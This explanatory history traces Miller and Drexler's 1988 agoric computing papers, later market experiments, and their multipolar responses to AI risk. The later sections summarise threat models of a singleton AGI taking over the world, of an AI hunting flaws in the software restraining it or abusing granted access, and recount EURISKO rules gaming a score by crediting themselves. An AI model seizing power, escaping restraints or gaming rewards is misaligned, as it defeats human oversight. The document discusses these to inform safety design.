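# Mark S. Miller and Eric Drexler: Their Collaboration on Markets, Open Systems and AI

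## How Miller and Drexler met and began working together, 1977 to 1988

Mark S. Miller is an American computer scientist who works on secure programming languages and electronic markets. K. Eric Drexler is an American engineer whose writing in the 1980s introduced the idea of molecular nanotechnology, which means building products with control over where each atom goes. The two met around 1979 and began exploring markets inside computers in 1983. In 1988 they published three papers proposing that programs should own, buy and sell the computing resources they use. They called such a system "agoric", after the agora, the meeting place and market of a Greek city. Both men later drew on these ideas in the debate over advanced AI.

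### Xanadu and solar sails

Miller came to this work through Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" for documents joined by links and spent decades trying to build Xanadu, a worldwide library of them. Miller read Nelson's book *Computer Lib* as a freshman at Yale, according to *The Curse of Xanadu* (Wolf, 1995), an unflattering history of the project for the magazine *Wired*. In 1976, aged 19, Miller went to Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, where Nelson was teaching, and presented his own plan for a Xanadu-like system to a baffled class.

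By 1977 Miller was working with Nelson. He described those years much later in an interview with the podcast Epicenter, published by Agoric, a company he co-founded and named after the 1988 papers. He and Nelson had both read George Orwell's *1984*, and they thought electronic publishing could end up serving either censors or readers. In 1977 a *Scientific American* column described public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages and sign them without first agreeing on a shared key. Miller telephoned Nelson in the middle of the night to say that they could prevent the Ministry of Truth. When US security officials held up distribution of the underlying research paper, Miller got a copy at MIT and anonymously mailed photocopies to computer clubs and magazines around the country. The government relented early in 1978. Miller has no particular reason to believe his mailing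 had any effect, but he says the episode radicalized him.

Drexler, meanwhile, was at MIT working on space travel. His 1979 master's thesis, *Design of a High Performance Solar Sail System*, was about large, thin reflecting sheets that sunlight pushes through space. He soon turned to much smaller machinery, and in 1981 he published a paper proposing that engineers redesign protein molecules, the machinery of living cells, to hold reactive chemical groups in exact positions. He argued that several generations of such devices would lead to machines that could build complex objects to atomic specifications. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes that paper in its history *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* as the technical origin of all his later work.

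Miller recalls meeting Drexler at a space conference in Princeton, "'79 maybe". That date fits a 1979 paper by Drexler on solar sails for the fourth Princeton conference on space manufacturing, which is listed in the bibliography of *Eric Drexler*, an entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists. Miller explained hypertext and Xanadu, and he recalls Drexler answering, "Do you know how important that is!" Miller says Drexler saw a value in hypertext that nobody on the Xanadu project had seen, and helped him appreciate it too.

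Miller did not say in the interview what that value was, but Drexler's later writing gives a good idea of it. In a letter opening *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) complained that the World Wide Web still lacked a feature he had thought crucial. Readers of a disputed document could not easily see the best criticisms of it, so critics could not reply where a reply would matter most. The remedy was a link that works in both directions. *The Open Society and Its Media* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of an author who refers to a fourth law of thermodynamics. A critic who knows there is no such law links an objection to that phrase. A one-way link would take readers from the objection to the original, but readers of the original would not learn that the objection exists. A two-way link lets them find the objection and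 then look for the best answer to it. These texts date from long after the Princeton conversation, so they are evidence of what Drexler came to want from hypertext and only a hint of what struck him that day.

In the summer of 1979 Nelson gathered his programmers in a rented house in Swarthmore. Project Xanadu's own chronology lists Miller among the six people who worked out the design there. They had meant to finish the software in three months but spent most of the time redesigning its data structures. After the summer Roger Gregory, the programmer who kept Xanadu going, took another house nearby, where Wolf describes Drexler as "a frequent guest and friendly critic". In an interview that a reader copied onto the technology site OSNews, Nelson called Wolf's *Wired* article libelous. He said Wolf had ignored Drexler's contributions to the team because including a recognized scientist would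 have spoiled the picture of a band of hobbyists. Nelson had a grievance against the article, and he did not list what Drexler contributed.

### Encapsulation and property rights

The two men met through hypertext, but their joint papers grew out of a conversation about programming. Miller was excited by object-oriented programming, a style of building software from units called objects. An object holds its own data and interacts with other objects only by sending and receiving messages. It can be a few lines of code or a large running database. The central rule of the style is encapsulation, which means that one object cannot read or change another object's contents directly.

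Without the rule, one program can erase another's work. Suppose a shop's computer records 10 lamps in stock. A sales program reads 10, subtracts the 3 lamps a customer has just bought, and prepares to write 7. Before it does, a deliveries program also reads 10, adds 5 new lamps, and prepares to write 15. Whichever program writes last erases the other's result, so the computer shows 7 or 15 when the shop has 12 lamps. Each program works correctly when run alone, but the two programmers relied on the same piece of memory without knowing each other's plans.

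If only a stock object can access the number, the sales program sends the object the message "remove 3" and the deliveries program sends "add 5". The object handles one message at a time, so the count ends at 12 whichever arrives first. Handling messages one at a time is a separate rule, which Miller and Drexler borrowed from the actor model, Carl Hewitt's theory of programs that communicate by messages. The object's author can also later change how it stores the count without breaking the other two programs, since neither uses the number directly.

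When Miller explained this to Drexler, Drexler replied, "oh, that's like Hayek's explanation of the utility of property rights." Miller says this moment, more than anything else, led to the agoric work.

Friedrich Hayek was an Austrian-born economist and a leading critic of central planning. His best-known argument against it, the knowledge problem, is that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people and cannot be gathered in one place. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, and people often cannot put what they know into words, so individuals have to make many of the plans themselves. As Miller retells Hayek, people make their plans without knowing one another's, yet carry them out in the same world. Property helps keep those plans from conflicting. A farmer who owns a field can decide what to sow next spring without asking what the neighbors intend,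 because nobody else may plow it. The stock object has the same kind of control over its number.

Miller described the conversation decades later and gave no date for it. Drexler's view appears in a paper they wrote together. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) quotes a sentence that Hayek published in 1960 about giving each person a known range in which to act, and rewrites it to say that object-oriented programming "secures to each object a known space within which it can decide". The paper compares early programs to Robinson Crusoe on an empty island, with nobody to coordinate with. As programs grew, one part began altering shared data in ways that another part did not expect, so programmers divided the data among owners. Miller and Drexler conclude that computer science "has reinvented the notion of property rights". They present the comparison as a joint one and don't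 say who thought of it first. The paper therefore confirms that Drexler held the view in 1988, but the account of the conversation itself rests on Miller's memory.

Hayek's owners have knowledge and purposes of their own, while the stock object has only what its programmer put into it. Miller and Drexler allow for this in their rewritten sentence, where it is the programmer who can make full use of his knowledge. They also remark that simple programs have no moral claim to freedom or dignity, so the case for leaving decisions to objects has to rest entirely on results. Software does have one advantage over law, since a computer system can make a trespass impossible instead of punishing it afterwards as a court would.

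That last advantage depends on how strictly the system enforces the boundary. Ordinary object-oriented languages mainly protect programs from each other's accidental errors. Miller came to want protection against deliberate interference too, which led him to capability security, a design in which an object can use another only if it was given the means of access, was created with it, or created it. He has spent much of his career since then working on such systems.

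### Why bigger computers seemed to rule out a central planner

Encapsulation had divided up data, but not processor time and memory. Operating systems in the 1980s still allocated these by general rules that their designers had fixed in advance, and Miller and Drexler regarded this as central planning in Hayek's sense. The designers cannot know which of a thousand programs has urgent work at a given moment, or which could easily manage with less memory. The programmers may well know, and they can build that knowledge into their code.

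On a small machine the waste hardly matters. But Miller recalls that he and Drexler were thinking about a much more advanced future, with computers built by nanotechnology. In their 1988 paper they anticipated desktop machines more powerful than a billion mainframes of the time. Miller says it was clear to them that central planning would not work at that scale, and that order would have to come from many loosely connected parts following common rules.

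Miller argues that central planning would not become practical even if computers became a billion times more powerful, because firms and households would have those computers too. Their affairs would become harder to follow just as fast as the planner improved. In the debate of the 1940s and 1950s over socialist planning, supporters hoped that the new electronic computers would at last make it practical, but they pictured a planner with computers directing an economy that had none. Miller thinks the knowledge problem gets worse as the participants grow more sophisticated, because they then know more that they cannot articulate.

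This is a good answer to the claim that raw computing power settles the matter. It is weaker as a proof that a planner must fail, since it does not show how much a planner needs to know to do tolerably well. In 1988 Miller and Drexler offered no measurements on this point, but forecast that fixed rules seemed "doomed to gross inefficiency" in large systems with many kinds of hardware and software. They based the forecast partly on nanotechnology and partly on the variety of computing that already existed, from experimental parallel supercomputers to millions of personal computers linked by telephone lines, satellites and people carrying floppy disks. They still expected some planning, and imagined "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", much as companies run by managers exist within a market economy.

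### The circle around them, 1983 to 1988

In the acknowledgments to the 1988 papers, Miller and Drexler date the start of their work on computational markets to 1983. Miller was already working in industry by then. After graduating from Yale in 1980, he joined the research laboratory of Datapoint, a Texas computer company then strong in networking, where Nelson later joined him. He then moved to Xerox PARC, the California research center that developed many features of the personal computer.

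Drexler was writing *Engines of Creation*, which appeared in the spring of 1986 and made nanotechnology a subject of public discussion. He described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including copies of themselves and extremely small, powerful computers. He also described how such machines might get out of control or strengthen oppressive governments. One of his proposals for coping with these dangers was a hypertext publishing system, an idea Miller had explained to him at Princeton. It would help the public find out which arguments had survived criticism. Drexler gave Miller special thanks in the book's acknowledgments. Xanadu Australia's bibliography of Xanadu lists eleven pages of the book, along with a paper on hypertext and the evolution of knowledge that Drexler first submitted to a conference in 1987.

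Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute the year the book was published. Like the book, the institute was meant to address both the benefits of the coming technologies and strategies for avoiding their misuse. Miller later became a senior fellow there.

In the 1988 papers, Miller and Drexler thanked more than sixty people. They included Nelson, Gregory and Stuart Greene from Xanadu, and economists including Milton Friedman and his son David. Two founders of AI research were also thanked, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. Others were Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, Phil Salin, who was building a computer network for trading information and expertise, and Salin's wife Gayle Pergamit, a business consultant who later wrote a book on nanotechnology with Drexler and Peterson. In 1983 Salin and Pergamit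 had persuaded Gregory to move Xanadu to California. For ideas, Miller and Drexler named Hewitt, Minsky, Nelson, the AI researcher Doug Lenat, the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the biologist Richard Dawkins and "most especially Friedrich Hayek". They also thanked Datapoint's technology center, the Foresight Institute, Xerox PARC, and the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford for making the research possible.

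In April 1988 the software company Autodesk announced that it would buy 80 percent of Xanadu, and Miller left PARC to work on it full time. He wrote in *The Open Society and Its Media* that he did so because he feared the dangers of nanotechnology and felt "incredible excitement" about its promise. He thought at the time that better media for public argument were the only hope of dealing with those dangers, but he had given up that view by 1994. Miller and Drexler's three joint papers also came out in 1988, in *The Ecology of Computation*, a collection edited by the physicist Bernardo Huberman.

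## The 1988 papers on markets inside computers, and what became of them

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler 1988), the central paper of the three they wrote together, describes the whole design, from the rules that every object must obey to a public trade in software services. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller 1988) gives procedures for auctioning processor time and renting out memory. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler 1988) compares markets with other settings in which programs might evolve. Miller and Drexler had not built an agoric system, and they offered the auction and rental procedures as a starting point for others to criticize and improve.

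### What objects own

In an agoric system, each object controls whether to share its information, access and resources. Information is the data inside an object, which encapsulation protects. Access is the ability to send messages to a particular object. Under capability security, an object can get access to another only by receiving it from its own creator, receiving it in a message from an object that already has it, or creating the other object itself.

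A game on an office computer therefore cannot search the machine for the payroll and open it unless an object that already has access to the payroll gives it that access. The payroll object can also stay simple, because it does not have to check every sender's credentials.

Resources are mainly processor time and memory. A common kind of scheduler gives each running program an equal turn on the processor, so a program can get more time by splitting into several. If one of two programs sharing a machine splits into three, its share of the time rises from half to three quarters. In an agoric system a program must pay for its turns, so splitting gains it nothing, because the three parts have only the original program's money to spend.

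The owners of a machine charge software objects for using it. Those objects pass the cost on to the objects they serve, perhaps adding a royalty for their own authors, until a human user pays the bill. If that user owns the machine and all the software, the money returns to them. The prices are still useful, because an object can infer from a high price for memory that others want the space badly, without knowing who they are or why.

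Miller and Drexler thought that charging for each use would also change how people build software. In 1988 companies mostly sold copies. If a programmer wanted to combine five expensive programs into a simple new one, each owner would demand close to the full price of a copy, because someone might buy the new program just to get at one of the five. The new program would then cost at least as much as all five together. With a small charge per use, an occasional customer would pay only for what the program does. This depends on preventing people from copying the software, so they suggested running it on guarded remote machines, or in sealed boxes that erase their secret keys if tampered with.

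Most objects would be too simple to bargain, so they would rely on business agents, objects that specialize in buying and selling. A program that needs a lookup table, for example, could use an agent to choose among several designs. The agent could monitor how the program uses the table and switch to a cheaper design later. Agents would also need a way to judge whom to trust. Because a seller with a bad reputation could return under a new name, Miller and Drexler expected buyers to look for good reputations rather than rely on bad ones as warnings. A newcomer could post a cash bond, which it would lose if it performed badly. Reputation services could buy from sellers anonymously, as restaurant reviewers do, and sell their findings.

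### Auctioning processor time

When each slice of processor time is sold to the highest bidder, a program can't raise its bid until it gets some processor time. If the price stays above its first bid, it never runs. Drexler and Miller compared this to "trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". Their solution was to raise bids automatically. Each program chooses a starting bid and a rate of increase, then waits while its bid rises.

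Suppose program A bids 10 and rises by 1 at each step, while program B bids 5 and rises by 3. Who runs depends on when the processor becomes free:

| Step at which the processor becomes free | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | A | 5 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | A | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | A | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | B | 13 |

The winner pays the second-highest bid. In a single sale, a program for which the slot is worth 12 can therefore bid 12, since it will pay less if its rivals bid less. If winners paid their own bids, it would have to guess the lowest bid that would win. Bidding is more complicated when sales repeat and bids rise over time. Drexler and Miller point out that a program that can wait will pay less on average if its bid rises slowly, because it tends to win when prices are low.

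They also wanted to guarantee that every program with enough money eventually runs, so they put a ceiling on starting bids. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has risen past the ceiling, no new bid can get ahead of it, and only a limited number of bids are already higher. If every bid starts at zero and rises at the same rate, the programs take turns.

### Renting memory

Memory would belong to landlords, who would set the rent by auction and evict any object that could not pay. An object that others used often could pay its rent from the fees it charged them. One that others rarely used but might badly need, such as a plan for dealing with an approaching asteroid, could charge them a retainer for staying available.

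Eviction does the job of what programmers call garbage collection, freeing memory that nothing needs any more. Two useless objects that refer only to each other are a hard case, because a collector that keeps everything some object refers to will keep both forever. Suppose each has 10 units of money and owes its landlord 1 a day. Any retainers they charge each other leave their combined money unchanged, so rent uses up their 20 units in ten days. This works even if the objects are on the machines of companies that distrust each other. An older method moved such objects onto one machine to check whether anything else needed them, which would have exposed one company's software to the other.

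With retainers, each client would like the others to pay, so Drexler and Miller treated a retainer as an investment. Say an object must raise 10 units, and one client will use it 8 times and another twice. Both clients estimate their use and, if they answer honestly, the heavy user invests 8 units and the light user 2. The object then adds a surcharge of 1 unit to each use and returns that money to the clients in proportion to their investments. After ten uses, the heavy user has paid 8 units in surcharges and received 8 in dividends, so its net cost is the 8 it invested.

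If the heavy user understates its need as two uses, each client invests 5. The estimates then total four uses, so the object sets the surcharge at 2.5. The heavy user pays 20 in surcharges and gets back 12.5, so its net cost, including its investment, is 12.5. An honest estimate minimizes a client's cost as long as the other clients' estimates are accurate in total. A client that has information about the errors in the others' estimates can still profit by misstating its own.

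An object can also use the prices of memory and processor time to decide whether to store a result or recompute it on request. Miller and Drexler's rule is to store the result as long as the rent is lower than the rate of requests times the cost of recomputing it. If requests come 4 times an hour and each recomputation costs 3 units, storage is worth up to 12 units an hour, so the object keeps the result at a rent of 10 and deletes it at a rent of 15. If the price of processor time then doubles, recomputing costs 24 units an hour, and storing the result is worthwhile even at a rent of 15.

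### Markets, nature and EURISKO

Miller and Drexler hoped that software in such a system would improve by variation and selection, as living things do. Which traits selection favors depends on the environment. Animals survive by eating other organisms, so evolution favors what Miller and Drexler call "teeth and armor". Trees compete too, spending energy on tall trunks to avoid one another's shade. In a market without theft, a software object can get what it needs only by offering something that another object will accept in exchange. They concluded that selection there would favor productive sellers and cautious buyers. Sellers would still compete, but by serving customers better.

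The comparison with nature somewhat favors markets, because Miller and Drexler used an ideal market without theft. They defended this choice by arguing that software can make theft impossible, and that even in human economies trade links one industry to the next, while predation links species in nature. They did not claim to have removed fraud, monopoly, booms and slumps, or the difficulty of paying for goods that benefit everyone. They called many of their points hypotheses, and wanted people to test them by running a system open to outside contributors.

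They also drew a comparison with EURISKO, an AI program by Doug Lenat in which rules of thumb created and judged other rules. Each rule had a score for "interestingness", and rules with higher scores got more processor time. One rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the program had judged interesting. Lenat limited such parasites by keeping some rules from evolving, but those rules could then no longer improve.

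Miller and Drexler proposed replacing the score with money that no rule could create. A rule would have to pay for processor time with money earned from other rules or from people outside the program. A ring of rules that only rewarded one another would go broke, just as the two useless objects do. The people outside would pay only for final results, so every rule inside could still change. This is a convincing remedy for rules that award themselves credit, but a rule could still sell worthless work to a careless buyer, so their market needs wary customers.

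### The cost of trading

Buying and selling inside a computer also takes processor time and memory. If recording a payment takes as much work as a hundred additions, it makes no sense to charge for one addition. Miller and Drexler answered this objection with an argument that the economist Ronald Coase had made in 1937. Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He explained that finding a trading partner, negotiating and keeping accounts all have costs, and a manager who gives instructions avoids much of them.

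Miller and Drexler expected objects to form "firms" for the same reason. Very small objects would work together without accounting. Somewhat larger ones might keep accounts for planning, but would not negotiate. Only large objects would trade freely, since the overhead would be a small part of each deal. Competition would determine the right sizes. The reply defends the idea in principle, but it leaves open how large an object has to be before trading is worth the overhead, and the scheme's usefulness depends on that.

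They also asked why nobody had already built an agoric system if the idea was so good. One reason they gave was that better programming tools had let small groups of people who trusted one another write ever larger programs, so the need was not yet pressing. Another was that markets work best in large, varied systems, and most systems had been small. They suspected culture had also played a part. The big research networks served universities and governments, where people who wrote useful software earned a reputation for it and did not need royalties.

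### Experiments with computational markets

Don Lavoie, Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh of George Mason University introduced the 1988 papers to other economists in "High Tech Hayekians", a 1990 article that proposed research topics in the economics of computation. Tulloh later co-founded the company Agoric with Miller.

In the first serious test, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) at Xerox PARC built Spawn, a market for idle time on a network of office workstations. Programs bid for slices of time in second-price auctions. With one-minute slices, the system lost about 10 percent of its computing power to overhead, mostly because of diagnostic records and a shared file server. With two-minute slices, the loss fell to 7.6 percent. That fits Coase's argument, since trading used a smaller share of computing power when the trades were larger. But an ordinary operating system switches between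 programs many times a second, and Spawn did not show that a market could work at that speed.

Programs received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulation of 64 machines, three programs with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received processor time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. On a network of six machines, a program with 70 percent of the funding got about 60 percent of the processor time.

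Waldspurger and colleagues also examined the kind of rising bids that Drexler and Miller had proposed, using three bidders whose bids rose by $1, $2 and $3 per auction. Drexler and Miller had predicted that the price would settle near the sum of those rates, and it did average $6. But their prediction assumed many similar bidders and small fluctuations, and with only three bidders the price kept swinging between $3 and $8. Waldspurger and colleagues proposed dropping the auction and dividing the processor in proportion to each program's funding, which gives a stable price and much less overhead.

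Researchers kept building such systems. In *Tycoon*, Lai, Huberman and Fine (2004) at HP Labs described another market for shared computers and reported short waits and fair shares in preliminary tests. A year later Lai asked why so many enthusiastic publications had led to so few working systems. He thought system designers still doubted the value of the economic approach and its relevance to their work.

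*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two working auctions, one of them for PlanetLab, a network of computers that researchers shared. Some users could not or would not accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the designers let them buy immediately at a higher price. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2009) describes a market in which users inside Google bid for long-term quotas of computing. A simulated auction then sets one price for each resource. The bidders are people planning ahead for their projects, whereas Miller and Drexler had imagined programs trading from moment to moment.

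### AMiX, E and Agoric

The American Information Exchange, or AMiX, was a market for people from the start. Phil Salin, a friend of Miller and Drexler, was building this trading network in the 1980s. Its customers bought and sold information and consulting services online, several years before most people had heard of the web. Chip Morningstar, who led the engineering team, calls it possibly the first smart-contracting system in *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets* (2020). A smart contract is an agreement whose terms a program helps to carry out. Morningstar's view is an insider's judgment, but AMiX did include digital contracts and a way of settling disputes, according to Fourmilab's *CONTINUITY* (2021).

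The software company Autodesk invested in AMiX in June 1988, two months after announcing its purchase of Xanadu. John Walker, a founder of Autodesk, found AMiX the hardest of the company's ventures to explain. In *Understanding AMIX*, written before the software was finished, Walker (1989) tried to persuade colleagues to keep supporting it. In August 1992, under new management, Autodesk (1992) announced that it would give up both AMiX and Xanadu because they did not fit its core business. Autodesk had lost interest, but its decision was not much of a test of the idea, since few people were online to trade.

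Miller kept working on the foundations. He founded the company Agorics in 1994 and revived it as Agoric in 2018, according to Outlier Ventures' *Founders of Web3*. In between, he developed E, a programming language that uses cryptography to extend capability security to objects on different machines. American export controls still covered strong cryptography, so his group released E from the United States without it. A Canadian collaborator, Tyler Close, put the cryptography back in and distributed the complete language from the Caribbean island of Anguilla.

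From 2007 Miller served on the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. He worked to make a secure version possible, in which a program can run someone else's code and give it only the access it needs. Agoric builds on that version to let ordinary programmers write smart contracts, including contracts that run on blockchains, shared records that many computers keep in agreement. A contract can create a right, such as an option to buy something next month, and another contract can sell that right. In the interview that Agoric published, Miller said the company also planned to use the rising-bid auction from the 1988 papers to schedule work on its own blockchain.

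He no longer puts the market first, though. In the same interview he said that "price and adaptive price behavior is not the important early step". He thinks a secure system of rights has to come first, so that people who know little of one another's plans can combine their programs safely. The 1988 papers had already made encapsulation the foundation of the design, so his emphasis has changed more than his view. The new emphasis also fits what happened, since programmers adopted encapsulation almost everywhere while auctions for processor time stayed rare.

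Miller explains that a company can manage without real prices on its own machines. Programs in a Google data center rate how urgent their work is, and the scheduler accepts these ratings without checking them. He calls this "a cheap analogue of prices". It works because the company chooses who may use the machines and can deal with anyone who abuses them. A system open to strangers lacks this protection, so Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs anyone's programs, has to charge for every step of computation. Miller thinks the main purpose of such charges is to prevent terrible uses of the machine, and that finding the most efficient use matters much less.

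## Many AI services or one agent: the argument from 1988 to today

### "The marketplace of mind"

The 1988 papers were mainly about dividing up computing resources, but *Markets and Computation* has a section on artificial intelligence called "The marketplace of mind". Miller and Drexler thought an agoric system could work without AI but might speed up progress in AI. They also thought that a large market of programs would in a sense become intelligent itself.

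Miller and Drexler began with the problem of collecting knowledge for AI programs. Many programs of the 1980s worked from rules supplied by human specialists, and collecting the rules was slow. The knowledge was scattered across society, and most people who had it gained nothing by putting it into software. Miller and Drexler wanted them to be paid for it. A chemist who sells copies of her rules for choosing a solvent soon loses control of them, because any buyer can pass them on. If she instead puts the rules into a software object that answers questions for a fee, she can keep them private for a while and earn something from each answer. Eventually others learn the same rules, and competition pushes the fee down toward the cost of running the program.

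Miller and Drexler then argued that a market of such objects could be intelligent as a whole. They compared it to human society, which is arguably the most intelligent system known, since no individual could match what the computer industry alone achieves. They also responded to the view that society is stupid. Its structure is far from ideal, but presumably so is the brain's. Committees and crowds can behave foolishly, but judging society by them is like judging a person's intelligence by the behavior of the intestines. Individuals can do some things that groups cannot, but this doesn't make society stupid, just as being unable to speak Urdu didn't make Newton stupid.

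A society typically has no goals of its own, though the people and firms in it have many, so Miller and Drexler needed a measure of intelligence that did not require a system to have goals. They took it from intelligence tests, in which someone other than the test-taker sets the problems. One can likewise judge a society by the range of goals it can achieve for individuals, and by how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. Elsewhere in the 1988 papers, they imagined a box with a window through which someone passes problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box containing a person can solve more kinds of problems, and one containing an industrial civilization can solve vastly more. They concluded that intelligence is separable from individuality, consciousness and will.

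The measure is a reasonable way to compare what systems can do, but it can hide large differences between them. A million mathematicians can check a million proofs at once, but they can't check a single proof in a second, as a fast enough machine might. The measure also doesn't show whether a system has a will, just as an intelligence test score doesn't show a person's many goals. Society is a plausible example of great intelligence without a single will, so the argument shows that great intelligence doesn't require one. Whether a particular AI system has a single will depends on how people build and use it.

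### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew attention to a very different possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann summarize his scenario in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* before replying to it. In it, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, emerges suddenly, ahead of any rival. It takes over the world and becomes a singleton, a single agent that holds decisive power.

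The singleton then pursues its utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes by how desirable they are. If its designers had told it to make as many paperclips as possible, it might turn most of the solar system, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom therefore thought safety would depend heavily on giving the system the right goal beforehand. He agreed that a gradual arrival of AGI would be safer but considered a sudden one more likely.

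### Drexler's AI services

Drexler knew this argument well, since he worked across the hall from Bostrom at Oxford. Around 1990, Drexler had discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write up his ideas. After what he admitted in a 2018 talk were "decades of procrastination", he did so in a long report on what he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

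In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, each of which performs a task with limited time and resources. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to automate any human task, including the tasks that make up AI research. Researchers would automate these one at a time, with one program designing neural networks, for example, and another adjusting the settings of a learning algorithm. By 2018, Drexler said, programs could outperform people at some of this work. Each advance makes the next one faster, so progress could accelerate greatly without any program that rewrites itself.

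Some services would develop other services. If a company wanted software to plan its deliveries, one service would ask what the company needed, and others would suggest designs, build the software, test it and monitor it. The same services could later produce an assistant for chemists. Together they could provide whatever their clients asked for, which Drexler regards as a form of general intelligence, but no single service would need a goal beyond its own task.

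Drexler's favorite example is translation. An excellent system for translating chemistry books would need knowledge of chemistry, and perhaps of history and human psychology, but it would only take in text in one language and return text in another. He concludes that a system can have a great deal of knowledge about the world without having any plans for it.

CAIS includes agents. Drexler calls a self-driving car an agent because it plans and acts to reach a destination. But the car doesn't need to be able to develop better AI. A separate development service can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send improvements to every car. Drexler sees little reason to build an agent that keeps transforming itself, because the services could already do anything useful that it could, with less risk.

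Drexler had changed his picture of nanotechnology in a similar way. *Engines of Creation* described assemblers that could copy themselves, but he later favored factories in which no single machine can copy itself. His report also lists encapsulation, one of the programming ideas he and Miller had discussed years before, among the software practices that CAIS follows.

### Miller's argument from institutions

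Miller begins his reply to Bostrom with organizations. A corporation or government can do far more than any individual, and it doesn't work like a human mind. Peterson and colleagues therefore regard large institutions as superintelligences that already exist, and civilization as the greatest of them. Miller gave a talk on this idea in May 2018. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, people have experience aligning organizations with their goals, even if they don't yet know how to align AGI.

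Much of that experience concerns dividing power. Peterson and colleagues note that political philosophers spent centuries asking who should rule before questioning whether there had to be a single ruler. Miller, Peterson and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute develop the point in *Gaming the Future*, which they published online and Duettmann updated in 2024. Its chapter on AI discusses the US Constitution, whose framers did not count on good rulers. They limited officials' powers and set institutions against one another, accepting slower government to avoid tyranny. The chapter compares this to the computer security principle that a program should have only the access it needs to do its job.

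Applied to AI, this means many systems that serve different people, with none able to dominate. Peterson and colleagues argue that if people can give the first AGI a suitable goal, they should also be able to prevent it from taking over, and could then work on distributing the technology widely. This step is weak, because a company that can choose its own system's goal may not want to give up its lead by distributing the technology. The history of institutions is also only a partial guide, because institutions are made up of people, who can refuse orders or leak secrets. A company that replaces its staff with copies of an AI system may lose that protection.

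Division of power also depends on computer security, because an AI could look for flaws in the software meant to restrain it. Peterson and colleagues predicted that attack software would find previously unknown flaws before AGI arrived, and current AI models can do this. They write that most of the techniques for building secure systems, including capability security, have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. But people have built trillions of dollars' worth of software on weaker foundations. Peterson and colleagues hope that secure systems can grow alongside the old ones, as personal computers did alongside mainframes.

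Limiting access can't prevent every abuse. An accounting program needs access to the accounts, and it might use that access to steal. Peterson and colleagues therefore combine security with other ways of managing an agent, such as choosing it carefully, inspecting how it works, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. They expect each method to make up for weaknesses in the others.

### Could an AI plan centrally?

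Miller's point about faster computers applies to the idea that a superintelligent AI could do the central planning that human officials could not, since firms and households would have AI too. The chapter in *Gaming the Future* also warns against trying to combine everyone's preferences into one agent's goal. Even in ordinary software, programmers divide knowledge among specialized pieces rather than putting it all in one place.

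This argument is strong when everyone has AI of similar quality, but Bostrom's scenario is about one system that is far ahead. A singleton also wouldn't have to plan every detail. Peter McCluskey makes this objection in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to *Gaming the Future*. He points out that some companies use shares to get their employees to pursue a common goal, profit, and that these companies don't plan their employees' work more centrally as a result but, if anything, trust them more.

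A singleton could likewise choose one goal and let many subordinate systems compete to serve it. It could run an agoric market on its own machines, since Miller and Drexler designed such markets to work even when one person owns all the hardware and software. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a singleton to delegate, but it does little to show that a singleton can't exist.

### The 2019 event and where the two men differ

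On May 17, 2019, a few months after Drexler's report appeared, the Foresight Institute hosted him, Miller and the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University for an evening on alternative approaches to AI. According to Foresight's newsletter, all three gave presentations, and Duettmann then led a discussion. The institute published recordings of both parts as *Decentralized Approaches to AI*.

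According to the invitation, each speaker had outlined a positive future in which people and AI systems coexist in a multipolar world, where power is divided among many. Such a world would avoid the risks of trying to align a singleton with human values. The speakers were also due to explore conflicts between their approaches, and Drexler and Miller differ clearly in emphasis in their published work.

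Drexler concentrates on how people engineer AI. If a port wanted an AI system to manage its ships and cranes, he would divide the work so that no part needed open-ended goals. One service might propose schedules and another check them, while the port's managers made the important choices. Miller would be more concerned with rights and security, including what the system could control, who owned the equipment and who could stop the system if it misbehaved. *Gaming the Future* even says that people need not worry about an AI system's goals if it can pursue them only through voluntary cooperation. Drexler puts more effort into how to avoid creating systems with dangerous goals.

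The approaches can work together, and Peterson and colleagues say that their proposal has some similarity to Drexler's work on AIs restricted to particular problems. They also quote his suggestion in *Engines of Creation* that "AI systems can control AI systems". But Miller and Drexler published these arguments separately, Drexler as sole author of the CAIS report and Miller in his work on institutions and AGI with Peterson and Duettmann. In their joint papers from 1988, Miller and Drexler say that intelligence doesn't require a will and that markets can combine scattered knowledge.

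### Would people build agents anyway?

After Drexler's 2018 talk, someone asked whether a system that could learn and do anything would be more useful than separate services. Drexler replied that "agents are great", and that the question is what kind and for what scope. He doubted that it made sense to train one system to do everything. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a tennis-playing robot seemed to him separate tasks, with no obvious single reward for learning all of them.

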